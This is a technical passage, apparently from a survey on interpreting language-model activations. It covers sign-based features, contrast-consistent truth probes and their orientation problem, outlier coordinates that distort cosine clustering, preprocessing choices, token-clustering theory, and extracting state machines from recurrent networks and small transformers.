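In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla argues that researchers don't need to learn directions. On this view, each coordinate of a model's activation map works as an independent binary switch. Its sign carries the content, and its size reflects the model's confidence. A feature is then a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of signs.

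To find these patterns, Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded the signs of its activations. He then chose 50 example tokens for each of 175 categories, such as animals or professions. He included a coordinate in a category's pattern if its sign separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary well enough. For example, a coordinate that is positive for 90% of animals and 40% of all other tokens would barely qualify. To classify a token, the method counts how many of its signs match the pattern.

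The method separated the categories well in four language models, with an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The patterns were less accurate on tokens in running text, with averages of 0.72 to 0.86 in the three models for which the paper gives figures. Nalagatla also kept only the signs of the final activation map and used them to predict the next token. The correct token was among the top five predictions in 60% to 93% of cases.

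The controls show that the sign patterns depend on training and contain real information about the categories. With random sets of tokens in place of real categories, the best single coordinate rarely exceeded an AUC of 0.64 to 0.69, depending on the model, while the weakest real categories scored 0.70 to 0.76. In two untrained models with random weights, no category was detectable. When Nalagatla shuffled the signs between coordinates, next-token accuracy fell to zero.

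These controls don't show that individual coordinates are the model's features, because none of them changes the coordinate system. If we applied the same random rotation to all the activation maps, the angles between them would stay the same, and we could still measure those angles by counting matching signs. Two maps with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart and would agree on about two thirds of their signs, compared with half for maps at right angles. With 2,560 coordinates, chance would typically change that share by only about one percentage point. Sign counting should therefore work in almost any coordinate system if the members of a category point in similar directions.

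Repeating the analysis after such a rotation would test the claim more directly. But if accuracy fell, the cause might be a few very large coordinates that the rotation had mixed into all the others. In the original coordinates, using only signs limits the influence of these large values.

Each feature also uses many coordinates, about 900 on average for the patterns that Nalagatla found without labels in Qwen 3.5-4B. Flipping a feature's signs had no effect on the model's output until roughly 200 to 500 had been flipped. Counting matches is equivalent to taking the inner product of a token's signs with a vector of +1s, −1s and 0s. That vector is a direction in activation space, although the method restricts its weights to those three values.

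Flipping a feature's whole pattern during text generation suppressed the concept, while flipping the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. As another control, Nalagatla forced the pattern's coordinates to their predicted signs, which also had little effect. He takes this as evidence that the sign matters and the size doesn't. But most of the important coordinates already had the predicted sign, as he acknowledges, so this edit barely changed the activations.

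The comparison with SAEs is also uneven. In Gemma 3-4B, the sign patterns had an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single SAE entry, but each pattern combines about 200 coordinates chosen using labelled examples. A classifier trained on 20 SAE entries scored 0.958. The evidence is stronger for the practical claim, that sign counts can detect known categories with little computation, than for the claim that each coordinate is an independent switch.

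### Finding truth without labels

For some directions, the sign carries essential information. Burns and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. It does this without true/false labels, using the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

The researcher writes each statement twice, for example "Cats are mammals. Yes" and "Cats are mammals. No". Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the model's activation maps for the two versions. A probe, which is a small classifier, turns each map into a number between 0 and 1:

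p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

where θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. It would also be zero for a probe that always output 0.5, so the other term favours confident outputs by pushing the smaller number towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

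However, answers of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, because the loss doesn't depend on which number belongs to which version of the statement. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every p into 1 − p, since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u). If each pair's numbers add up to one, this has the same effect as swapping them. A probe that gives high values to true statements then fits as well as one that gives high values to false statements.

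For pairs that don't add up to one, the reversal can change the loss, but for reasons unrelated to truth. Answers of 0.9 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.13, while the reversed answers of 0.1 and 0.7 have a loss of 0.05. The reversed probe has a lower loss here only because the smaller of its two answers is closer to zero.

A few labelled statements can show which end of the direction corresponds to true statements, much as an anchor fixes the sign of an independent component. If the probe separates true from false statements 80% of the time, one randomly chosen labelled statement has an 80% chance of identifying the correct end, and a majority vote over five independent ones has a 94% chance.

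Sentences joined by "and" can also show which end of the direction means true. Suppose that A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A correctly oriented probe labels A, B and "A and B" as true, false and false. A reversed probe labels them false, true and true, which is inconsistent because "A and B" can't be true if A is false. If this happens often, the researcher should reverse the probe. This check works only if the direction still tracks truth in compound sentences. Negation can't reveal the orientation, because a statement and its negation get opposite labels whether or not the probe is reversed.

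### Testing opposite statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differ only by a negation, such as a claim that a group is inferior and the same claim with "not", while others express contrasting views in different words. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement, giving four inputs per pair, which let them test whether a probe's answers stayed consistent when the meaning was reversed.

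The researchers used two new measures, polar consistency and the contradiction index. Polar consistency compares agreement with the safe statement to rejection of the harmful one, and becomes negative if the probe's preference depends on whether the input ends in "Yes" or "No". The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In one example, the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and gives the harmful statement 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". Polar consistency is about 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17, which they interpret as a clear and consistent separation.

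Neither measure can detect a reversed probe. Replacing each of the four numbers p with 1 − p leaves both results unchanged, even though the probe now favours the harmful statement. Polar consistency is also zero for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so a value near zero does not show that the probe has learned anything. To find out which end is safe, Sadiekh and colleagues had to use labels to measure how accurately the probe separates safe statements from harmful ones.

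They applied the method to 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Larger models separated the statements more accurately, and models trained to follow instructions gave more stable results. The researchers also replaced "not" with a meaningless string such as "ttt". This worsened scores only in the models that had separated safe from harmful statements well, which suggests the successful probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. The result doesn't establish that the probes had found the models' beliefs, because the statements in each pair can also differ in how hostile or familiar they sound.

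Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected more generally that unsupervised searches of this kind can find a prominent feature other than truth. A probe can reach zero loss by using any yes-or-no property of a statement, such as whether it is about sport. For example, the probe could answer 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the statement is about sport, and the reverse when it is not. Each pair then adds up to one and the smaller number is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the answers don't depend on truth.

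A linear probe can learn this rule only if the model's activations contain a direction that combines the topic with the "Yes" or "No" ending. If several such directions exist, the loss does not favor the one for truth. Labels therefore help check the axis as well as choose between its two ends. A probe that does no better than chance on labelled statements in either orientation has found the wrong axis. High accuracy is stronger evidence for the right axis when the labelled set also includes statements for which truth and the likely alternatives disagree, such as false statements that sound familiar and true ones that sound hostile.

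## Dominant coordinates in transformers: how geometry changes the clusters

All the clustering methods so far compare activation maps by distance or cosine similarity. In many transformers, a few coordinates are so large that they mostly determine both. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) documented this in four language models. XLNet was the most extreme. In its last layer, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180.0, while the other 767 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

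If we treat the large coordinate as constant, it adds 180² = 32,400 to the inner product of two unrelated tokens, while the contributions of the other coordinates mostly cancel. Each token's squared length is 32,400 plus 767 terms that average about 0.6, or roughly 32,860. Their cosine similarity is therefore about 32,400/32,860 = 0.986, an angle of less than 10 degrees. Without the large coordinate, the cosine similarity would be about 0.01.

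Timkey and van Schijndel measured a lower average in that layer, at most 0.887, probably because the coordinate isn't constant. If it were near zero on just 5% of tokens, the average would fall to about 0.89. Another of their tests supports this explanation. They computed the cosines of 500,000 random token pairs, removed the large coordinate and computed them again. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the figure was 4.6% after removing one coordinate. A constant coordinate would have raised all the cosines without much changing which pairs were most alike.

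The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. Clusters based on ordinary cosine similarity may therefore group tokens by these properties instead of by meaning.

### Large values in newer models

The problem persists in some recent models but not all. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components were enough to explain 90% or even 95% of the variance, and the number needed rose again in the very last layers. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number needed changed gradually.

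A few tokens can cause such a collapse. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports a coordinate in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the topic of a question. In a biology question, it averaged 147 across layers on the word "biology" but 2,048 on the marker that opens the text.

Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, the other tokens are at zero there, and the remaining 1,535 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The large coordinate then has a variance of about 64,000, which is 98% of the total. K-means with K = 2 will put the extreme tokens in one cluster and the rest in the other. This solution scores very well on two common measures, explaining 98% of the variance with a silhouette of about 0.99, but it does not distinguish among the other 99.9% of tokens. Researchers can guard against this by leaving out the opening tokens and reporting how many tokens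 each cluster contains.

Models often depend on the large coordinates, so it may not be safe to delete them. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, disabled two of them in BERT. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect. The size of these coordinates correlated with how often a token appeared in the training data.

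Roh and colleagues set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer of Qwen-3-8B. On multiple-choice questions, zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

These tests don't show exactly what clustering would lose. Setting a coordinate to zero when it is normally in the hundreds gives the later layers an input unlike those they were trained on. The damage may come from losing the coordinate's usual level, whereas clusters depend on how the coordinate varies between tokens. Replacing each value with the coordinate's average would remove that variation but keep the usual level. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates in individual late layers and found that the ones that most influenced cosine similarity were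 not the ones that most influenced the model's predictions.

### What each repair does

Researchers can reduce the influence of large coordinates in several ways, and each changes the clusters differently.

| Repair | Effect on distances | Effect on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Centring over samples | Ordinary distances stay the same, but cosines change | Ordinary k-means finds the same clusters, while spherical and sign-blind k-means may not |
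| Scaling each map to unit length | Only differences in direction remain | Strong maps lose their extra weight |
| Standardising each coordinate | Every coordinate has the same variance | Large coordinates lose their dominance, but nearly constant, noisy ones gain influence |
| Removing the top principal components | Differences along those components disappear | Clusters that differ only along them merge |
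| Whitening | Every principal component has the same variance | High-variance directions lose their dominance, but noise can bury real clusters |

The order of centring and scaling matters. Scaling the XLNet maps to unit length without centring them first leaves typical tokens only about 0.17 apart, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. Centring first removes the part the maps share, but the direction of a map close to the mean is then mostly noise, and scaling gives that map as much weight as any other.

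Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in quality in later layers. It doesn't remove extreme tokens, though. In the example with values of 8,000, they would still lie about 32 standard deviations from the mean in that coordinate. Standardising also counts correlated coordinates separately, so a pattern that appears in ten coordinates has ten times the weight of a pattern in one.

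Whitening prevents this by rotating the data to their principal components, which are uncorrelated, and scaling each to a variance of 1. But it also shrinks real differences between clusters. For example, suppose the data have 100 uncorrelated coordinates and form two clusters of equal size, with centres at 10 and −10 on the first coordinate and a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster on every coordinate. The two clusters explain 50% of the variance before whitening but just under 1% afterwards, because the first coordinate now has the same variance as each of the other 99. Removing the top component would be worse, since the two clusters would then have the same centre.

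Whitening also needs many samples. If there are fewer maps than dimensions, such as 500 tokens from a layer with 4,096 coordinates, whitening generally makes every pair of maps equally distant, which removes all information about clusters. Even with somewhat more maps than dimensions, the smallest components are mostly estimation error, and whitening enlarges them the most.

### Centring defines which patterns are opposite

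Suppose two maps are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost the same. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. So whether two activation maps are opposite depends on the point we measure them from.

This matters especially for sign-blind clustering, where each cluster's template is the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ over that cluster. This average equals Σ + mmᵀ, where m is the cluster's mean map and Σ is its covariance matrix. When the mean is much longer than the typical variation around it, the template points almost exactly along the mean.

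In the XLNet example, a single template along the mean would reproduce 98.6% of the total squared strength. More templates would divide one narrow cone into slices with nearly parallel axes. As with ReLU outputs, all the inner products would be positive, so the method would in effect be ordinary spherical k-means. Its high explained variance would mostly come from the mean.

The choice of mean can decide a map's sign after centring. A value of 5 is 2 above average in a corpus where that coordinate's mean is 3, but 2 below average in a corpus where its mean is 7. A mean over all tokens also gives the most weight to common ones, such as commas. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether two maps are opposite, even with the same model and text. They need to state which tokens the mean covers and whether they computed it separately for each layer, text or position.

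EEG researchers deal with the choice of reference point using a form of centring called average referencing, which subtracts the mean of a map's own entries from each entry. This would subtract about 0.15 from every entry of the XLNet map and leave the dominant one near 180.

Sign-blind clustering works on EEG partly because an earlier step removes the mean over time. The filter that von Wegner and Laufs used to remove fluctuations below 1 cycle per second also brings each electrode's average close to zero, which centres the EEG maps over samples before clustering. Language-model activations don't go through such a filter, so the researcher has to centre them explicitly.

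### How similar unrelated maps are

To interpret a cosine of 0.1 between a map and a template, we need to know what cosine to expect by chance. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/d. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first coordinate axis, the squared cosine equals the square of the first entry of the unit vector along the second direction. The squares of this vector's d entries sum to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

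The average absolute cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.10 for 64 dimensions and 0.012 for 4,096. By this standard, an absolute cosine of 0.1 is ordinary between two EEG maps from 64 electrodes but about eight times the average in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates.

However, the formulas assume that the data vary equally in all directions. The number of coordinates overstates the variety in real activations, so d needs to be replaced with an effective dimension. A common choice is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ of the principal components:

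PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

PR ranges from 1, when one component has all the variance, to d, when all d components have the same variance. For unrelated centred maps, the average squared cosine is exactly 1/PR if each pair is weighted by the product of the two maps' squared lengths. This weighting makes strong maps count more, as they do in modified k-means.

For example, suppose one component has half the variance of a 4,096-dimensional layer and the others share the rest equally. PR is then about 4, so the weighted average squared cosine expected by chance is 0.25 instead of 0.00024. If the data are normally distributed and every pair counts equally, the average is still about 0.12. For the same layer, Li and Subramani's measure would be 3,277, the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. Studies that report an effective dimension should therefore say how they computed it.

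The effective dimension also determines how much distances vary. For unrelated, normally distributed maps, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/PR) times its mean. This ratio is 18% when PR is 64 and 2.2% when PR is 4,096, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart when the effective dimension is high, an effect called distance concentration.

Concentration makes the silhouette hard to interpret. Suppose two clusters in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and centres 10 apart. Two maps from the same cluster are typically 90.5 apart, and two from different clusters 91.1. The silhouette is therefore only about 0.006, even though the clusters are 10 standard deviations apart along the line between their centres and hardly overlap. In high dimensions, a silhouette near zero is weak evidence against clusters.

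A related effect is the appearance of hubs, items that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. A map's average squared distance to the other maps is its own squared distance from the mean plus the total variance, so a map close to the mean tends to be closer to the others. In 4,096 equal dimensions, a map whose squared distance from the mean is 5% below average has squared distances to the others that are 2.5% below average, which is more than the typical variation of 2.2%.

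*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports hubs in networks that connect tokens with similar input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In all six models studied, the hubs were punctuation and newline tokens. A clustering method that links nearest neighbours could join unrelated words through such tokens. Centring the maps and then scaling them to unit length reduces this problem by putting all maps at the same distance from the origin.

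### Can evenly spread activations form clusters?

Data are isotropic if they vary equally in all directions. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropic data can't contain clusters, because good clusters require small distances within clusters and large ones between them, while isotropy requires all distances to be large. If they are right, whitening is a poor preparation for clustering, since it makes data isotropic in this sense.

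Mickus and Attieh tested this by training sets of embeddings to predict labels in four language tasks. As the labelled groups became more distinct, the embeddings became less isotropic. The correlations between the silhouette and a measure of isotropy ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. They present their argument as an explanation for an earlier result by Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that highly anisotropic embeddings gave high-quality clusters.

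The general claim is false. Four tight, equally large clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are clearly separate, yet the variance is the same in every direction. The argument mistakenly treats isotropy as a matter of total distance. The measure that Mickus and Attieh use rescales the variances first, so it depends on how equal they are, not on how large. Moving points within a cluster closer together lowers the total distance without necessarily making the variances less equal.

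The claim holds in a narrower form that matters for wide networks. After centring, the K templates, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the clusters are very tight, the data have almost no variance outside those dimensions. Ten such clusters in a layer with 4,096 coordinates therefore have an effective dimension of 9 or less. This can explain the experiments, because training on a few labels pulls the embeddings toward a few points.

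Anisotropy does not imply clusters. A single elongated cloud and a round cloud with one large constant coordinate are both anisotropic, but neither has clusters. Mickus and Attieh ask what structure exists in modern, highly anisotropic language models if anisotropy implies clusters. Dominant coordinates can account for much of the anisotropy in these models without any clusters.

### Clusters in data that have none

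K-means can explain much of the variance even in a single elongated cloud. For normally distributed points on a line, the best two templates split the points at the mean and explain 64% of the variance, and the best four explain 88%. If one such component accounts for half the variance of an activation space, two templates along it explain about 32% of the total and four explain about 44%, even though the data has no gaps.

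These divisions can also be reproducible. The direction of greatest variance hardly changes between random restarts or between samples of text, so k-means will divide the activations at nearly the same places each time. As with independent components, agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that the clusters are distinct states. The usual EEG criterion for choosing K doesn't help either, because it barely penalises extra templates in a wide layer.

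A better test compares the result with random data that have the same mean and covariance as the activations:

1. Estimate the mean map m and the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Draw as many random maps as there are real ones from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Run the whole analysis on them, including any scaling, the restarts and the choice of K.
4. Repeat with new random maps, and check how often the random data score as well as the real data.

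Suppose the real data consist of two equally large, very tight clusters on a line. Two templates explain almost 100% of the variance in these data, but only 64% of the variance in random data with the same variance. This 36-percentage-point difference is evidence of structure that the covariance can't explain. If real and random data both gave 64%, the templates would only show that the data vary along a line.

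Shuffling each coordinate separately between tokens is a weaker control. It preserves the values in each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates, so real activations would probably score better than the shuffled data even if they had no clusters.

Templates can explain more variance in the activations than in covariance-matched random data simply because the activations aren't normally distributed, even if they don't form useful clusters. In the earlier example, where one token in 1,000 had a value of 8,000, two templates explained 98% of the variance. In matched random data they would explain about 62%, because the same variance would be spread over all the tokens. The real data would therefore pass the test because of a few extreme tokens, so the comparison is worth repeating without them. Testing claims about sequences of states requires random data that also preserve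 the similarity between neighbouring tokens, as EEG surrogates preserve each electrode's rhythm.

### Token clusters predicted by theory

Theory also gives a reason to expect clusters in transformers. In simplified models, attention (the step that passes information between tokens) moves each token's vector toward a weighted average of the others, with more weight on similar tokens. Similar tokens therefore move closer together with each layer. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) shows that in such a model all the tokens of a text eventually merge, but only after long periods in which they form several clusters. These intermediate arrangements are called metastable.

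Some versions of the theory predict two opposite end points. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies attention with the same symmetric matrix A in every layer. The pull between tokens x and y depends on xᵀAy, which stays the same if both vectors change sign. The tokens are most stable in a tight group around the leading eigenvector of A or, equally, around its negative. All the tokens of one text gather at the same end point, so in this model the sign can distinguish texts but not tokens within a text.

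In other models, tokens from the same text can separate. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each layer has different random weights, as in a real transformer before training. It proves that two tokens must end up either at the same point or at opposite points, and that the probability of ending up at opposite points can be positive. In simulations, opposite groups also appeared with more than two tokens. Clustering that ignores sign would merge these groups and hide the only remaining difference between the tokens.

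*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) also finds that tokens collapse to one of two opposite points when attention is fixed. If attention changes quickly from layer to layer, clusters can persist between those points. The paper compares a token to a ball on a hilltop, which rolls down one side or the other if the hill is still but can stay near the middle if the hill moves fast enough.

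Training may also counteract the clustering. Isobe and colleagues added a trainable feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Tokens clustered in the early layers, stayed clustered through the middle and could move apart near the end if that improved the output. The simulations used 64 tokens in two dimensions, so they don't show that real models behave this way. Li and Subramani similarly found a collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and an expansion at the end. But the collapse coincided with unusually large coordinates, which could cause a collapse even if the tokens didn't cluster.

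*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) found that token vectors became more alike in GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, tested on 100 prompts of 200 randomly chosen tokens each. This happened even with skip connections, which carry each token's previous vector forward and might be expected to keep tokens apart. Random tokens are a limited test because they lack the structure of normal text.

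A forum post, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, reports broader experiments on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, so researchers can run it for more layers than it had in training. The texts included an encyclopedia article, a letter, computer code and part of the *Iliad*. One measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A share near 1 means that almost all the tokens point the same way.

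| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 to 0.97 at its highest |
| GPT-2 large and XL | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, 12 layers | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, run for more layers | about 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 layers | below 0.30 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1 by about layer 3 |

Tokens collapsed together more in untrained models than in trained ones. Their similarity is therefore largely a product of the architecture, and in these models training reduced it. The post also used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave points unassigned, and found that trained ALBERT settled into several lasting groups, while the untrained version formed many brief ones and then merged them all. The theory also predicts that a measure of the tokens' overall similarity rises steadily through the layers. It generally did in the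 untrained models but never in the trained ones.

The high figure for GPT-2 small may come more from a dominant coordinate than from the clustering the theory describes. The cosines were not centred, and Timkey and van Schijndel had found an average cosine of 0.885 in the last layer of the same model, with one coordinate contributing 76% of it. Repeating the measurement after centring would show how much of the similarity remains.

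The evidence for separate groups has a similar weakness. The post allowed clusters as small as two tokens, so HDBSCAN would probably find some in random data too, and the post doesn't compare its results with covariance-matched data. We should also expect groups to last for several layers, since each layer only adds to the residual stream and tokens that start close together will usually stay close.

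## Networks trained on known state machines: a test of recovered states

Clusters from a model trained on ordinary text are hard to judge because nobody knows how many states the model has, or whether it has any. Researchers can instead train a network on sequences from a state machine they specify themselves. They then know how many states the machine has, how it moves between them and which state it was in at every step, so they can measure how closely the clusters match the true states.

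The simplest such machine is a deterministic finite automaton. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no, one or two 0s, and the fourth records that three in a row have occurred.

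### Turning clusters into an automaton

Recurrent networks also read one symbol at a time, updating a single activation map after each. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained such a network on the language above and saw that its maps formed groups. They divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of N units into qᴺ cells. They treated each cell the network visited as a state and found its transitions by feeding in every symbol from there. They looked for the smallest q whose automaton agreed with the training data.

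Later researchers mostly replaced the grid with k-means. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on many strings and cluster the activation maps.
2. For each cluster and symbol, find the cluster where the network most often goes next.
3. Merge the clusters that are equivalent as states.

The last step uses the definition from automata theory that two states are the same if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Researchers can therefore choose too large a K on purpose and reduce it afterwards, which Marzouk calls the general rule for k-means in this work.

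*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) includes an example small enough to check by hand. The network learned Tomita 3, one of seven standard test languages, and its maps formed eight tight clusters. Clusters 2, 3 and 4 were all accepting. From each of them, the symbol "a" led to cluster 7, while "b" and the end-of-string marker led back to one of the three. Any further input therefore gives the same result from all three, so they are one state. Merging them, and then one other pair, left five states, which form the smallest automaton for the language.

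A K that is too small can't be repaired in this way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a K below the true number of states never gives the correct automaton, and that forcing maps from different states into one cluster tends to produce inconsistent transitions. A very large K is also a problem, because it leaves few maps from which to estimate each transition. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) used K = 20 for languages that need at most seven states, and found that the exact number made little difference to the results. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) took the smallest K whose automaton matched the network's answers on more than 99% of validation strings. Both papers assess K by behaviour, whereas the EEG criteria are based on fit.

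Merging states by behaviour also helps when the sign of a pattern may be arbitrary. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network, only four of the 20 units were active, each close to 1 or −1, so the states differed only in their signs. Clustering that ignores sign would have merged any two states with opposite patterns, whereas the merging step after ordinary k-means joins them only if they lead to the same outputs. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume in advance that a pattern and its negative mean the same thing, or decide how close to opposite two templates must be to be merged.

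### Can a continuous system have states?

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* warns that these methods can return an automaton that the network does not implement. Kolen built a small recurrent network and started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. After seven steps, some of the points gave a different output from the rest, and after 50 they had spread through the whole region the network visits. However small the clusters are in such a network, maps that start in the same cluster will eventually separate, even if they receive the same input. Keeping only the most common transition hides this separation. If 60 of 100 maps go to one cluster and 40 to another, the extracted automaton shows only the first transition.

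Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested their networks for this kind of instability. They had trained the networks with noise, which pushed the active units towards 1 or −1. When they displaced the activations from a cluster, the activations returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. The networks also made no errors on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100 symbols. Kolen's objection therefore does not apply to these networks, possibly because they were trained with noise.

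Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, allow a cluster to have several possible successors and give each a probability. They merge states when the probabilities of their future sequences are similar enough, and choose K according to how accurately the user wants the automaton to imitate the network. On film reviews and similar texts, they report over 90% agreement with the network, compared with below 60% for an earlier deterministic method.

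### Measuring how mixed the clusters are

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the clustering assumption on a much larger scale. They trained recurrent networks on 59 languages, each with a known smallest automaton of up to 12 states, and analysed the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. The four types of network were simple networks with tanh units, simple networks with ReLU units, LSTMs and GRUs. LSTMs and GRUs have gates that control what the network remembers.

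Their measure, ambiguity, is the entropy of the true states within a cluster. If a share p(q) of a cluster's maps comes from state q, and the automaton has n states, then

ambiguity = −Σ p(q) logₙ p(q).

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 if all its maps come from one state and 1 if they come equally from all n states. With n = 4, a cluster with 90% of its maps from one state and 10% from another has an ambiguity of 0.23. Muškardin and colleagues averaged ambiguity over clusters, weighted by size. The measure doesn't penalise splitting one state among several clusters, because a merging step can repair that later.

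K-means with 8n clusters reached an ambiguity of exactly zero in 58% of the networks, and averaged 0.018. It did better on GRU networks, where at least three quarters of the results had zero ambiguity. K-means probably did well for two reasons. First, a network may use a separate group of maps for each combination of state and latest symbol. The languages had up to six symbols, so this could require 6n clusters, fewer than the 8n available. Second, the GRU maps were easy to separate. In 88% of the GRU networks, flat boundaries could divide the true states without error, and k-means draws flat boundaries between clusters. On these networks, its ambiguity with 8n clusters was never above 0.034.

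ReLU networks had the highest ambiguity on average. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this is because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, whereas tanh units can settle near 1 or −1. Even with 8n clusters, the highest ambiguity across all the networks was 0.67, so a large K does not guarantee low ambiguity.

Splitting a cluster can never make the weighted average ambiguity worse, so ambiguity has the same weakness as explained variance. Mean shift, which looks for peaks in the density of the data, gave perfect clusters in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at one setting. But it found as many as 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 maps, so many of them must have held only one or two maps. The k-means result with 8n clusters is more convincing, because even a 12-state automaton gets only 96 clusters for about 10,000 maps.

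In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 to −0.96. This suggests that training improves the clusters, but the correlations don't show how much of the separation existed before training. Measuring that requires running the same analysis on an untrained network.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) makes that comparison for small transformers. He posted a first version in May 2026 and later replaced its experiments and main results. The data come from a hidden Markov model. Unlike an automaton, it moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities, and the observer sees only a symbol that the current state produces, also at random.

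X's machine has four states and six symbols. Its transition probabilities are the same at all three levels of observability, meaning how clearly the symbols reveal the state. In the easy setting, the first state produces its most common symbol 78% of the time. This falls to 45% in the medium setting and 24% in the hard one, where all the states produce similar symbols.

For each setting, X trained five two-layer transformers from different random seeds, 15 in all, until their predictions were almost as good as theoretically possible. He ran k-means with K = 4 on activation maps from one place in the model and used Hungarian matching to pair the clusters with the true states. He then fixed the clusters and counted how often each cluster followed each of the others in new sequences.

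The transition error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and estimated transition probabilities, averaged over the four states. For each state, with true probabilities p and estimates q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q agree. Giving every transition a probability of 0.25 would produce an error of about 0.37, so an estimate with an error near that is no better than assuming all transitions are equally likely.

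X used three controls. One shuffled the cluster labels, another assigned labels at random, and the third repeated the procedure on an identical but untrained transformer.

| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, the untrained network gives almost the same transitions as the trained one, and its small disadvantage could easily be chance (p = 0.32). About 98% of the improvement over shuffled labels was present before training, so a comparison with shuffled labels alone would make the result look like a clear success when it isn't.

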